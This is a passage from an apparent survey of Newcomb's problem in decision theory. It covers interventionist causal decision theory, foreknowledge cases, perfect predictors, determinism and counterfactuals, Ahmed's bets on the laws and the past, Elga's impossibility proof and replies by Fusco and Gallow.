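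An intervention in the other sense is an event in the agent's world that makes her choose as she does. Stern defines it as a cause that the modeller leaves out of the graph and that is independent of the other causes of the variable it sets. The variable I stood for such an event, and could set the choice to "one box" or "both boxes" regardless of the agent's disposition.

Glymour and Meek suggest that evidential and causal decision theorists can both rank acts by conditional expected value and differ only in what they condition on. This requires interventions to have some chance of happening, because nobody can condition in the usual way on something that has none. Stern (2024), in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that a two-boxer who relies on impossible interventions is asking what would follow from a hypothetical act, which is closer to ordinary CDT than to using EDT's method with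 a different input. For the same reason, Stern denies that P(S1|do(A1)) is a true conditional probability, despite the notation. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the opposite thesis, that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

### Looking for an independent cause

In his 2017 blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz doubts that suitable events exist. He traces the predictor's mistakes to the same two sources as in the running example.

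In the predictor-error model, errors arise only when the predictor misreads the agent's disposition. The disposition is the only cause of the choice, so no event could set the choice independently of the disposition.

An interventionist might answer that such an agent has no real choice. Schwarz replies that she lacks only a strong kind of free will, the ability to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Almost nobody thinks robots have this ability, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents. He concludes that a theory of rational choice should not presuppose this kind of free will.

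The choice-error model leaves room for an independent cause of the agent's choice. We can redescribe her slips by supposing that she follows her disposition in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two, something unrelated to her disposition determines her choice, and it produces each act equally often. Half of these choices match her disposition anyway, so she still departs from it in 1 per cent of cases.

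But this cause may have nothing to do with the agent's reasons. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. They are independent of her disposition, as the definition requires, but also of her beliefs and desires, and she can't control them. If she ranked the acts by what follows from a muscle twitch, she would be evaluating something that happens to her rather than something she does.

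Some independent causes may be better candidates than a twitch. A player might think of the dominance argument for the first time in front of the boxes, in a way that no earlier examination could have foreseen. Her choice would be independent of the prediction but still reflect her reasons. But the predictor's accuracy limits how often this can happen. If predictions of such choices are right only half the time, then no more than one choice in 50 can have an independent cause at 99 per cent accuracy, and no more than one in 5,000 at 99.99 per cent.

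Stern describes how an interventionist two-boxer could accept this. The two-boxer can say that a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the model causes it, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, an agent facing the boxes should be confident that she is not making a genuine choice, but she should choose on the assumption that she is.

In the redescribed example, this means setting aside 98 per cent of the possibilities, including nearly all of those in which the predictor is right. Horgan's one-boxer set aside the cases in which the predictor is wrong, and the two-boxer's exclusion seems to need at least as much defence as his. In the predictor-error model, no agent makes a genuine choice in this sense, so she has no possibilities left on which to base her choice.

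### When an intervention is evidence

Even if suitable interventions exist, Glymour and Meek's method also requires that an intervention carry no information about the prediction. For this they rely on the *causal Markov condition*, an axiom of causal modelling. It implies that two variables in a graph are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have information about something they both affect. Nothing in the graph causes an intervention, so an intervention should be independent of the prediction.

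Schwarz, developing a point of Stern's, shows that this can fail when the agent is unsure of the probabilities in the model. His example is about smoking, but it also works with boxes. Let I = 1 be an intervention to take one box, I = 0 an intervention to take both, and O = 1 a full opaque box. The agent is certain that I and O have no causal connection, but she gives equal credence to two hypotheses about their chances. I = 1 and O = 1 each have a chance of 0.9 according to H1, and 0.1 according to H2.

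1. Her initial probability for a full box is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her probability for I = 1 is also 0.5.
2. I and O are independent under each hypothesis. If H1 is true, the chance of a full box is 0.9 whatever the value of I, and if H2 is true, it is 0.1.
3. But I = 1 is nine times as likely under H1 as under H2. By Bayes' theorem, P(H1|I = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.
4. Therefore P(O = 1|I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

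An intervention to take one box raises the probability of the million from 0.5 to 0.82, and an intervention to take both lowers it to 0.18. The expected payoff is then $820,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing. An agent who follows Glymour and Meek's method therefore takes one box because of a correlation she knows isn't causal, although the method was meant to prevent such choices.

Stern gives an example that involves no choice. Two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai for the same day. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other 0.4. Both treat the events as independent. You know that one of them is right about both chances, but not which one, so your probability for bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the meteorologist who gave the higher chances, and your probability for bad air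 rises to about 0.67. Stern concludes that the causal Markov condition constrains objective chances but not a person's degrees of belief.

### Averaging over causal models

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, had already proposed a repair based on Lewis's version of CDT. He treats each causal model, together with its probabilities, as a dependency hypothesis K. In Schwarz's notation, the value of an act is:

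EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(O|do(A) & K) × V(O)]

The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes O and the outer sum over the models K. The agent calculates the value of an act within each model, then averages these values, weighted by her present confidence in each model. As in Lewis's formula, the weights stay the same even if the act is evidence for one of the models. In the example with H1 and H2, each hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

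Schwarz notices that Stern's formula guards against misleading correlations twice, through the fixed weights and through do(A), and suggests that the weights are enough. By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is either full or empty. She can therefore use one model in which the predictor certainly foresaw one-boxing and another in which it certainly foresaw two-boxing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each, even if she conditions on the ordinary act rather than on do(A). She would then not need interventions, so it wouldn't matter whether any exist.

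A conversation with Stern changed Schwarz's mind about this. Schwarz explains in *IDT again* that the two models violate the *minimality condition*, a standard assumption that a causal graph has no arrows that its probabilities don't require. If the box is certain to be empty, its contents don't vary with the prediction, so the probabilities don't require an arrow from the prediction to the contents. But that arrow represents the predictor filling the box, which is part of the story.

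An agent who knows the predictor's success rate therefore seems to need a single model that includes the whole correlation between choice and prediction, and with only one model, averaging over models makes no difference. Schwarz adds that the agent's decision can hardly count as an intervention, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. If she conditions on the ordinary act instead, the expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

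This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the intervention to be an event. A two-boxer who treats it as an operation can use the single model, apply do(A) and still get $500,000 and $501,000. She can also keep Lewis's dependency hypotheses, since he never required them to be causal models that satisfy the minimality condition. But she can't claim, as Glymour and Meek do, that the two camps share a rule and disagree only about what sort of event a choice is. She has to defend the operation as the right way to compare acts, and one-boxers will dispute that.

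### Agents who have seen the outcome

Interventions can also become evidence when the agent knows something about the effects of her choice. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021), Stern calls such choices "exotic" and describes one he credits to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will rob one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood tonight, chosen at random, and will break down the door if necessary. Your infallible crystal ball shows that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself now, which would hurt your foot and not deter the burglar.

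If you kick the door down, your chance of being burgled is one in 1,000. If you don't, and only you or the burglar could break it, you are certain to be burgled. Yet your kick doesn't influence which house the burglar picks. The kick and the burglary are both possible causes of the broken door, and information about a shared effect makes independent causes correlated. Similarly, someone with food poisoning who learns that her lunch was safe has more reason to suspect her dinner. The causal Markov condition allows this correlation even if the kick is an intervention.

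Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2024), compares three ways of dealing with such evidence:

- Under ordinary CDT, the agent updates on everything she knows, including what the crystal ball showed. She then supposes that she performs each act, and holds fixed whatever the act does not influence.
- Under Hitchcock's rule, she first supposes that an intervention sets her act, and only then updates on what she knows.
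- Under Stern's rule, she updates on her ordinary evidence. She then supposes that interventions produce both her act and the event she has foreseen.

Under Hitchcock's rule, you should kick the door down if you care enough about your belongings. Under Stern's rule, you suppose that the door will be down for reasons unrelated to you or the burglar, so your risk is one in 1,000 whether or not you kick, and you shouldn't hurt your foot by kicking. Under ordinary CDT, your estimate of the risk depends on how likely you think you are to kick the door, but the estimate is the same for both acts, so again you shouldn't kick.

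A small addition to the running example produces the same disagreement in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a bell rings after the agent has chosen if, and only if, the prediction was right, and that a crystal ball shows her that it will ring. The values of the acts are then:

| Rule | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Hitchcock | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
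| Stern | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Hitchcock's rule favours one box here because it keeps the prediction correct while the act varies, much as Horgan's backtracking did. It doesn't favour one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Gallow counts knowledge of the future as foreknowledge only if the future event causes it, and knowledge of a predictor's record comes from earlier cases. So an agent who treats her choice as an intervention can have reason to take both boxes when she knows that the predictor is generally right, and reason to take one when she foresees that this particular prediction will be right.

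Gallow sides with ordinary CDT, using a case with the same structure. Santa has put a toy in one of two gifts, yours or your sister's, and coal in the other. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose contains the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow replies that doing so gives you good news about your gift but doesn't change what is in it. Suppose your sister had the sticker instead and paid $90 for permission to put it on her own gift. Anyone who could see inside the gifts would think she was wasting her money, whichever one held the toy.

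This case also counts against Glymour and Meek's diagnosis. Gallow observes that two people can agree that a choice is an intervention and still disagree about where to put the sticker. That seems right, so settling whether choices are interventions would not end the dispute between EDT and CDT.

Stern and Hitchcock agree, against Gallow, about a case in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking, and an oracle reports that a future medical test will find your lungs black. Stern thinks you may as well smoke, because the damage is coming anyway. Gallow adds the stipulation that nothing else is likely to blacken your lungs. You then know that they will blacken, but not that they will blacken *whatever you do*. If you smoke, you are probably killing yourself, and if you find yourself refusing, you have reason to doubt the oracle.

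Gallow has a simpler objection to Stern's rule. You can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you treat that gain as the result of an outside intervention, it will arrive whichever sum you take, so the rule permits you to take the $1. Stern answers that if you are certain the gain will come from your own choice, the choice isn't genuine and rational standards don't apply to it. This answer seems no better than permitting you to take the $1, because a person who can pick up either sum should take the $100, and a theory of choice should explain why.

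### Constraints on the chances of a choice

Stern's rule needs a justification, since people normally update on what they have learned and not on a special way it might have come about. In 2021 he appealed to *evidential autonomy*, the idea that a genuine choice must be independent of anything the agent already has evidence about. In *The Chances of Choices* he looks for a deeper reason, and for a way to save Glymour and Meek's method from the example with H1 and H2. He explains in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* that he wants to save the method because he is unwilling to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a case in which people get paid for being irrational. He would like to reconcile two-boxing with the truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off.

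He considers two constraints. One is *chance transparency*, under which a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. H1 and H2 violated this because they gave the intervention different chances, 0.9 and 0.1. If both had given it the same chance, it would not have been evidence for either, and the probability of a full box would have stayed at 0.5.

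The result holds in general. Suppose that every hypothesis i, with weight αᵢ, makes X and Y independent and gives X the same chance c. Then in the agent's average of the hypotheses:

P(X|Y) = [Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y)] / [Σ αᵢ × Pᵢ(Y)] = c

So learning Y doesn't change the probability of X, and learning X doesn't change the probability of Y.

Stern supports chance transparency by appealing to the view that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. This view is not enough, because a person may know directly that she is reaching for one box and still have no idea whether the chance of her doing so was 0.6 or 0.9.

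Transparency also doesn't help with crystal balls, where the correlation arises even if the agent knows all the chances. For these cases Stern considers *chance indifference*, which says that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. Before you look into the crystal ball, kicking the door and leaving it alone might each have a chance of 0.5. Once you learn that the door will be down, the chance that you kick it rises to about 0.999, because a burglary is so unlikely, and your choice is no longer genuine. You can avoid this by treating the fallen door as the result of an intervention, as Stern's rule requires.

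Chance indifference is a demanding condition. As Stern acknowledges, people often come to a decision already inclined one way by their upbringing, genes or personality. A predictor can use these inclinations, and the better it reads them, the fewer of the choices it predicts will count as genuine. The constraint therefore makes genuine choices independent of predictions mainly by excluding the predictable ones.

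Stern doesn't insist that either constraint is true. He says a reader who finds them implausible may have the beginnings of a new argument against CDT from within the interventionist approach. Such an argument would threaten the attempt to derive two-boxing from conditional expected value, but it wouldn't affect Lewis's version of CDT, which doesn't require choices to be independent of predictions.

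### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers have held that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to her own acts. On this view, she is in no position to predict what she will do while she is still deciding. Stern connects evidential autonomy with two versions of the view, Isaac Levi's claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction" and Wolfgang Spohn's claim that there should be no probabilities for acts.

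Newcomb's problem can still arise without probabilities for the agent's own acts. The usual definition of P(S1|A1) divides by P(A1), but a follower of EDT could take the figure of 0.99 directly from the predictor's record. The argument for two-boxing requires only that it pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

Other problems require them. In one of Gallow's cases, you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two-thirds of the time, or a white coin, which lands tails two-thirds of the time. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

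If you are in fact going to flip the black coin, you will lose $90. If you are going to flip the white coin, the oracle's news is about that coin, and flipping the black one instead would have been worth $30 on average. Let b be your probability that you will flip the black coin. Under CDT, flipping it is worth

$30 × (1 − b) − $90 × b = $30 − $120 × b

This is better than nothing only if b is below 0.25. CDT gives no advice until b has a value, and then its advice changes as you begin to follow it, because flipping the black coin looks worse the more confident you are that you will flip it. Gallow regards this sensitivity to self-prediction as a fault in CDT, though he thinks CDT is right that whichever coin you flip, the other offered more.

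James Joyce defends a more moderate position. Stern reports that Joyce and David Velleman hold that a deliberating agent who thinks of herself as free can have expectations about what she will do that need not match her prior evidence. She can therefore still assign probabilities to her acts without treating them as ordinary forecasts. If she learns that nearly everyone with her background takes both boxes, she can still be confident that she will take only one, because she has decided to.

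Joyce's position doesn't make her choice independent of the prediction. Let q be her probability that she will take one box. If the predictor's conditional accuracy is 99 per cent, her probability for the million is

0.99 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98 × q

The agent may be free to set q, her probability of one-boxing, without regard to the earlier evidence, but as q goes from 0 to 1, her confidence that the opaque box contains the million goes from 0.01 to 0.99. A two-boxer can accept this, since the argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on q.

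Frank Ramsey went further in 1929, in a passage that Stern quotes. He held that from the agent's point of view, her present choice is irrelevant to anything in the past, although other people, and she herself later, can treat it as a sign of the past. This would give interventionists the independence they want, but it is hard to justify when the agent knows the predictor's record as well as any onlooker does. If she announced that she was about to take one box, an onlooker could reasonably lay long odds that the million was there. On Ramsey's view, she would have no reason to make the same bet until she had chosen.

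## Perfect predictors and deterministic laws

Most of the predictors so far have made occasional mistakes. If the predictor is always right, one-boxers always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers always get $1,000, so the other two outcomes in the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, never occur. *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross 1985) and *Infallible predictors* (Sobel 1988) are devoted to this case. Taking one box can seem right here even for someone who would take both at 99 per cent accuracy.

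### Never wrong, or unable to be wrong

An *inerrant* predictor never makes a mistake but could have, whereas an *infallible* predictor could not have made one. A perfect record is compatible with either.

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) discusses a predictor that is certain to be actually correct, which is inerrancy in this sense rather than infallibility. He argues that it is irrational to think this certainty makes a difference, and that a well-documented cognitive illusion tempts people to think so.

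Neither EDT nor CDT gives special weight to the step from 99.99 to 100 per cent accuracy. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $979,000 at 99 per cent accuracy, $998,800 at 99.99 per cent and $999,000 at 100 per cent. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 at all three.

Someone who wants to take both boxes when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, but only one when it is perfect, also faces a problem if the predictor mixes two methods. Suppose it uses a perfect method 98 times in 100 and otherwise tosses a coin, so that it is right 99 per cent of the time. If she thinks one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing against the perfect method and $1,000 less against the coin, then on average it is worth $979,000 more, and she should take one box even though this predictor is only 99 per cent accurate.

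The dominance argument is largely unchanged if the predictor never errs. It compares what each act would pay given the contents of the opaque box, even though the agent performs only one of them. A careful electrician knows that she will never touch a live wire, yet she avoids touching it because of what would happen if she did. Similarly, a two-boxer can be certain that nobody will ever collect $1,001,000 and still hold that a one-boxer who found $1,000,000 in the opaque box would have collected $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

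In the running example, removing the errors makes the predictor-error model and the choice-error model identical, with A := D and S := D. Intervening on the choice still does not change the prediction, so the values of the two acts under CDT do not change. But now only the disposition affects the choice, so the doubts about whether any event could intervene on the choice apply to every agent.

Perfect prediction doesn't by itself make a problem unsolvable. Fischer's *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* describes Sobel's later treatment of agents who are sure that someone has predicted what they will do, but not sure what they will do. Sobel argues that some of these problems have no rational solution, because the agent would reject any choice once she reflected on having made it. He thinks Newcomb's problem does have a solution. A follower of CDT who decides to two-box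 would stand by her choice, because CDT still recommends two-boxing after she has decided on it.

An infallible predictor causes more trouble for two-boxers. If the opaque box is full and the predictor could not have been wrong, the agent can't take both boxes, so "taking both would pay $1,001,000" describes something impossible. What follows depends on why a mistake is impossible:

- The choice might fix the prediction, as with a crystal ball that shows the future. CDT then recommends taking one box.
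- The prediction might compel the choice. The agent then has only one option, though she doesn't know which, and there is nothing for her to decide.
- An earlier state of the world might fix both the prediction and the choice through the laws of nature. Anyone who thinks that people still make real choices in such a world has to explain what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### What a different choice would require

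Laws of nature are *deterministic* if any two possible worlds that obey them and match completely at one time also match at every other time. Suppose a predictor measured the complete state of the world last week and used deterministic laws to calculate that the agent would take only the opaque box. It filled that box, and she takes only that box.

If she had taken both boxes, it seems that last week and the laws would still have been the same, since she has no influence over either. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, makes this point about decisions generally. When we compare acts, we want to hold fixed whatever the agent can't control, including the past and the laws, but together these allow only one act.

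Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, closely follows Cian Dorr's "Against Counterfactual Miracles" (2016) in presenting this as a conflict between four plausible claims about what would have been the case if the agent had chosen differently:

1. No law of nature would have been broken.
2. The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. Some other fact would have been different.
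4. If two things would have been true, anything that necessarily follows from them would have been true as well.

Unbroken laws and unchanged initial conditions determine every other fact, so claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything would have been exactly as it is, which contradicts claim 3.

Lewis gives up claim 1. On his account, if you had chosen differently, a small miracle would have occurred just before the choice, and the prediction and the million would have been unchanged. The predictor would then have been wrong, even if it had measured everything correctly and calculated without error. Gallow finds it hard to believe that our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false if someone had made a different ordinary choice, such as deciding not to read his paper.

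Dorr gives up claim 2. On his view, the laws would have held without exception, and the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning. The differences could be tiny, such as slight changes in the positions of particles that grow into a different decision only at the last moment. A predictor that relied on a brain scan might not have detected them, so the million could still have been in the box. But a predictor that measured the complete state of the world would have detected them and left the box empty, unless its equipment had malfunctioned. Keeping the laws therefore doesn't clearly favour one-boxing or two-boxing unless the case specifies what the predictor measures.

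Giving up claim 3 is less attractive because nothing would then depend counterfactually on the agent's choice, so CDT would give every act the same value.

### Betting on the laws and on the past

McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that several philosophers have used this feature of counterfactuals to construct counterexamples to CDT. Arif Ahmed devised two, one about the laws and one about the past.

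Gallow adapts the bet on the laws as follows. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. She has to choose one of two bets:

| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the laws | $10 | $0 |
| Bet against the laws | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously bet on the laws. But suppose she evaluates the bets using CDT and Lewis's small miracles:

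- If she is going to bet on the laws, she will get $10. Betting against them would have required a miracle, and so would have paid $11.
- If she is going to bet against the laws, she will get $1. Betting on them would have required a miracle, and so would have paid nothing.

Betting against the laws pays $1 more in both cases, so CDT recommends that bet even to someone who is certain that the laws hold.

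In Ahmed's original version, the agent affirms or denies a deterministic theory that she thinks is probably true, and she cares only about being right. Under CDT, people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe this result as a bias against deterministic theories, and they blame the standard way of evaluating counterfactuals rather than CDT itself.

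Dorr's counterfactuals avoid the problem, because the laws would have held whichever bet the agent chose. But they fail if the bets are about the universe's initial state instead. Suppose she is certain that the universe began in a particular state, and the columns of the table are now "it began in that state" and "it didn't". On Dorr's view, a different bet would have required a different initial state. The same calculation then puts betting against the state she is certain of $1 ahead.

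Ahmed's bet on the past concerns what the past determines the agent to do. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she will keep her arm down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

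The agent is certain that determinism is true and that she cannot influence the past or the laws. If p is her probability for P, then under CDT with small miracles, raising her arm is worth $11 × p − $1 and keeping it down is worth $11 × p − $10, so raising it is $9 better whatever p is. Yet she knows that P is false if she raises her arm and true if she doesn't, so by raising it she would choose a certain loss of $1 over a certain gain of $1. Ahmed thinks she should keep her arm down. Kment agrees, and compares raising it to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

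In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz suspects that this answer appeals partly because of the wording. He imagines a bet on the proposition that everything is as it actually is. Nobody can lose that bet, so betting against it sounds foolish. But if someone who took it had bet against it instead, her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so she would have won. Propositions about "the actual laws" can cause a similar confusion. Ahmed also suggests that a bookmaker could settle the bet by watching the agent's arm. The payoff would then depend on what she does, and CDT would also recommend keeping her arm down.

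To avoid this problem, Ahmed offers another version in which the agent cares directly about what the distant past was like and also enjoys raising her hand. This seems to be Newcomb's problem with the past as the predictor, and Schwarz is inclined to think she should raise her hand. A convinced two-boxer can agree, so she has little new reason to worry about the bet on the past. The bet on the laws is harder to dismiss. Schwarz shares Ahmed's view that someone who wants to tell the truth and has strong evidence for a theory should affirm it.

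### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no other way of supposing an act gives the right answer about the laws and still recommends two-boxing.

Elga's proof covers every *suppositional* decision theory. These theories revise the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs an act, then use the revised probabilities to calculate the act's expected value. EDT revises the probabilities by conditioning on the act, while Gibbard and Harper use counterfactuals and Lewis uses dependency hypotheses. Elga requires only that the revised numbers are still probabilities and that they make the supposed act certain.

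Let L be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is more likely true than not. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with L, implies that she will now raise her hand. She faces one of two problems:

- *The bet on the laws.* Raising her hand affirms L and keeping it down denies L. She cares only about being right.
- *Newcomb on the past.* She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T for keeping her hand down. Raising her hand corresponds to one-boxing and keeping it down to two-boxing.

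If L is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. If L is true and she keeps it down, H must be false. Two of the eight combinations are therefore impossible, and the revised probabilities look like this:

| Supposed act | H and L | H but not L | L but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The proof then takes three steps:

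1. In the bet on the laws, affirming L is right with probability a and denying it is right with probability d + f. To recommend affirming L, a theory needs a > d + f.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M × (a + b) and keeping it down is worth M × d + T. To recommend keeping it down however small T is compared with M, a theory needs a + b to be no greater than d.
3. Step 1 requires a to be greater than d, and step 2 requires it to be no greater than d. No theory can meet both requirements.

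The right answer about the laws requires L to stay probable whichever act the agent supposes. But if L is true, the state of the world in 1900 must fit the supposed act, so the past varies with the act, which favours one-boxing. Elga also shows that no supposition can leave the probabilities of both H and L unchanged when L is more likely than not. Leaving both unchanged would require a = e and d = a + b, and since d + e + f = 1, a could be at most one half. But a would also have to equal the agent's probability for L, which is greater than one half.

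Elga, a causal decision theorist, considers possible responses without choosing one. James Joyce denies that cases like these are ordinary decisions. If L is true, one of the two acts is impossible, though the agent doesn't know which. Joyce therefore thinks only the possibilities in which L is false should affect her choice. In the bet on the laws, those are exactly the possibilities in which denying L is right. Schwarz points out that Joyce is therefore defending the answer Ahmed set out to discredit.

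Sandgren and Williamson's theory is more selective. Elga explains that it excludes combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses that the laws rule out. Sandgren and Williamson don't intend it to handle the bet on the laws by itself. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

Kment gives up more of CDT. He thinks an agent should use EDT to the extent that she believes facts beyond her influence determine what she will do, and CDT to the extent that she doesn't. In the running example, assuming the predictor is equally accurate either way, this weighting favours one-boxing if she thinks there is more than about a 1 in 980 chance that her choice is determined. Few people could rule out determinism with that much confidence, so in practice Kment's theory would often favour one-boxing.

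Another response is for the agent to suppose acts differently in different problems, holding the laws fixed when she bets on them and the past fixed in Newcomb's problem. Elga objects that a defender of this response would have to explain how the decision determines what she holds fixed, especially when a single decision includes both bets.

### Letting the prizes change the agent's credences

Elga's proof uses the same initial probabilities in both problems. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that these probabilities can change while the agent deliberates, because the prizes affect what she expects to do, which affects what she thinks the laws predict. By the time she acts, she may have different probabilities in the two problems.

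Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. If q is her probability that she will go, then under CDT going is worth $15 × q and staying is worth $10 × (1 − q). If q starts at 0.25, going is worth $3.75 and staying is worth $7.50, so she leans towards staying. As she becomes more confident that she will stay, she also becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

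Now suppose she faces a different offer from the same starting point. A predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. This is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. Going leaves her $5 better off whether or not the $20 is in her account, so she takes the bus, and on the way she becomes less confident that the $20 is there.

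She began with the same probabilities and made opposite choices, although no single set of probabilities would support both choices at the moment of acting. Fusco thinks the same is true of Elga's problems. Elga's proof shows that the agent can't make both choices with the same *final* probabilities, but CDT has a problem only if she can't make them from the same *initial* ones.

A critic could require her to face both problems at once, so that raising her hand counts in both. Fusco answers that this creates a third problem, in which the prizes are added together. Raising her hand probably wins the prize for affirming the true theory but gives up T. Keeping it down now dominates only if T is larger than that prize, so CDT has no special commitment to keeping it down.

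Fusco accepts that her reply makes an agent's beliefs about the world depend partly on the prizes, which she calls a modest exception to the usual separation between what people believe and what they want. Her theory is also more permissive than Brian Skyrms's version of CDT. In his version, an agent shifts her probabilities step by step towards whichever act currently looks better, so the woman who starts at 0.25 ends up staying for $10. Fusco would also allow her to go for the $15, since going will look better once she is confident that she will go.

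Changing the agent's probabilities may not solve the problem. If supposing an act never changes the probability of H, then a + b and d both equal that probability. So a can't be greater than d + f, and affirming L never looks better than denying it, whatever the agent expects to do. To get both of the answers Elga wants, the agent still has to hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past fixed in the other. Fusco says little about how supposing an act should work when L is true, and she denies that her theory has to choose between a different past and different laws. Her New Jersey examples avoid the difficulty because nothing in them rules out the woman going to one town while the money is in the other.

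### No broken law and no altered past

Gallow keeps claims 1 and 2 and gives up claim 4. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, as the interventionists do, but adds conditions that a model must meet to correctly describe what influences what.

One correct model contains the agent's choice and a variable for whether a law is ever broken. Neither influences the other, so if we change the choice, the laws remain unbroken. Another correct model contains the choice and the initial conditions, which stay the same if we change the choice. CDT then recommends betting on the laws and on the known initial conditions. It still recommends taking both boxes, because the choice doesn't influence the prediction.

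Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means in part that every combination of their values must be possible. He has an independent reason for this requirement, since without it a model could treat playing poker as a cause of playing cards. Unbroken laws and unchanged initial conditions together rule out a different choice, so no correct model contains variables for the laws, the initial conditions and the choice. As a result, if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would have been unbroken and the initial conditions would have been the same, but his semantics leaves it unsettled whether *both* would have been true together.

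This matters for a bet on the combined claim that no law is ever broken and that the universe began in a certain state. With the same payoffs as before, Gallow's theory gives no recommendation. He accepts this and thinks it unclear whether the combined claim is outside the agent's control, even though each half is. He compares the claim to one about an unflipped coin, which lands neither heads nor tails. You can't make the coin land heads, because flipping it might produce tails, and you can't make it land tails, because flipping it might produce heads. But you can make it false that the coin lands neither way by flipping it.

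Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, finds this hard to accept. Suppose one bet pays $1 if no law is ever broken and costs $1 otherwise, and a second bet has the same stakes on the initial conditions. On Gallow's theory, an agent who is confident of both should accept each bet, but the theory gives no answer for a single bet that combines their payoffs.

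Schwarz also questions Gallow's argument that the choice has no influence on the laws. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds in which the agent chooses differently all contain miracles, so whether a miracle occurs seems to depend on her choice. Gallow avoids this by also considering worlds in which she makes her *actual* choice in a slightly different way. These worlds contain miracles too on Lewis's account, so whether a miracle occurs doesn't vary with what she chooses. Schwarz replies that the actual world must be more similar to itself than any of these worlds are to it, so Gallow can't be measuring closeness by ordinary similarity.

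His most worrying objection involves a model with less specific variables. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. Given the actual initial conditions, a value of 1 leads to a history in which a certain event happens and the agent doesn't bet against it, while a value of 0 leads to a history in which the event never happens and she does bet against it. The model's variable for the laws records only whether unbroken laws of this general form hold, whichever number they contain. Every combination of this variable, the initial conditions and the bet is possible, so the model seems to pass Gallow's test. But in this model, if she had bet that the event never happened, she would have won. A past event would then depend on her present bet, which is what Gallow wanted to avoid.

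Gallow could exclude this model by restricting which variables are allowed, but the restriction would still have to allow the variable for whether a law is ever broken. Schwarz already doubts that such a variable belongs in a causal model, since it describes the whole universe rather than a local event.

Gallow's requirement that variables be distinct also gives different results for the two kinds of perfect predictor. If the predictor is merely inerrant, every combination of choice and prediction is possible, so a model can include both, and the million would still have been there if the one-boxer had taken both boxes. This applies even to a predictor that calculates from deterministic laws, because the laws could have been different or its equipment could have failed. But if a mistaken prediction is impossible in the strongest sense, the choice and the prediction aren't distinct, so no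 correct model can include both, and a two-boxer can't use Gallow's semantics to argue that the million would still have been there.
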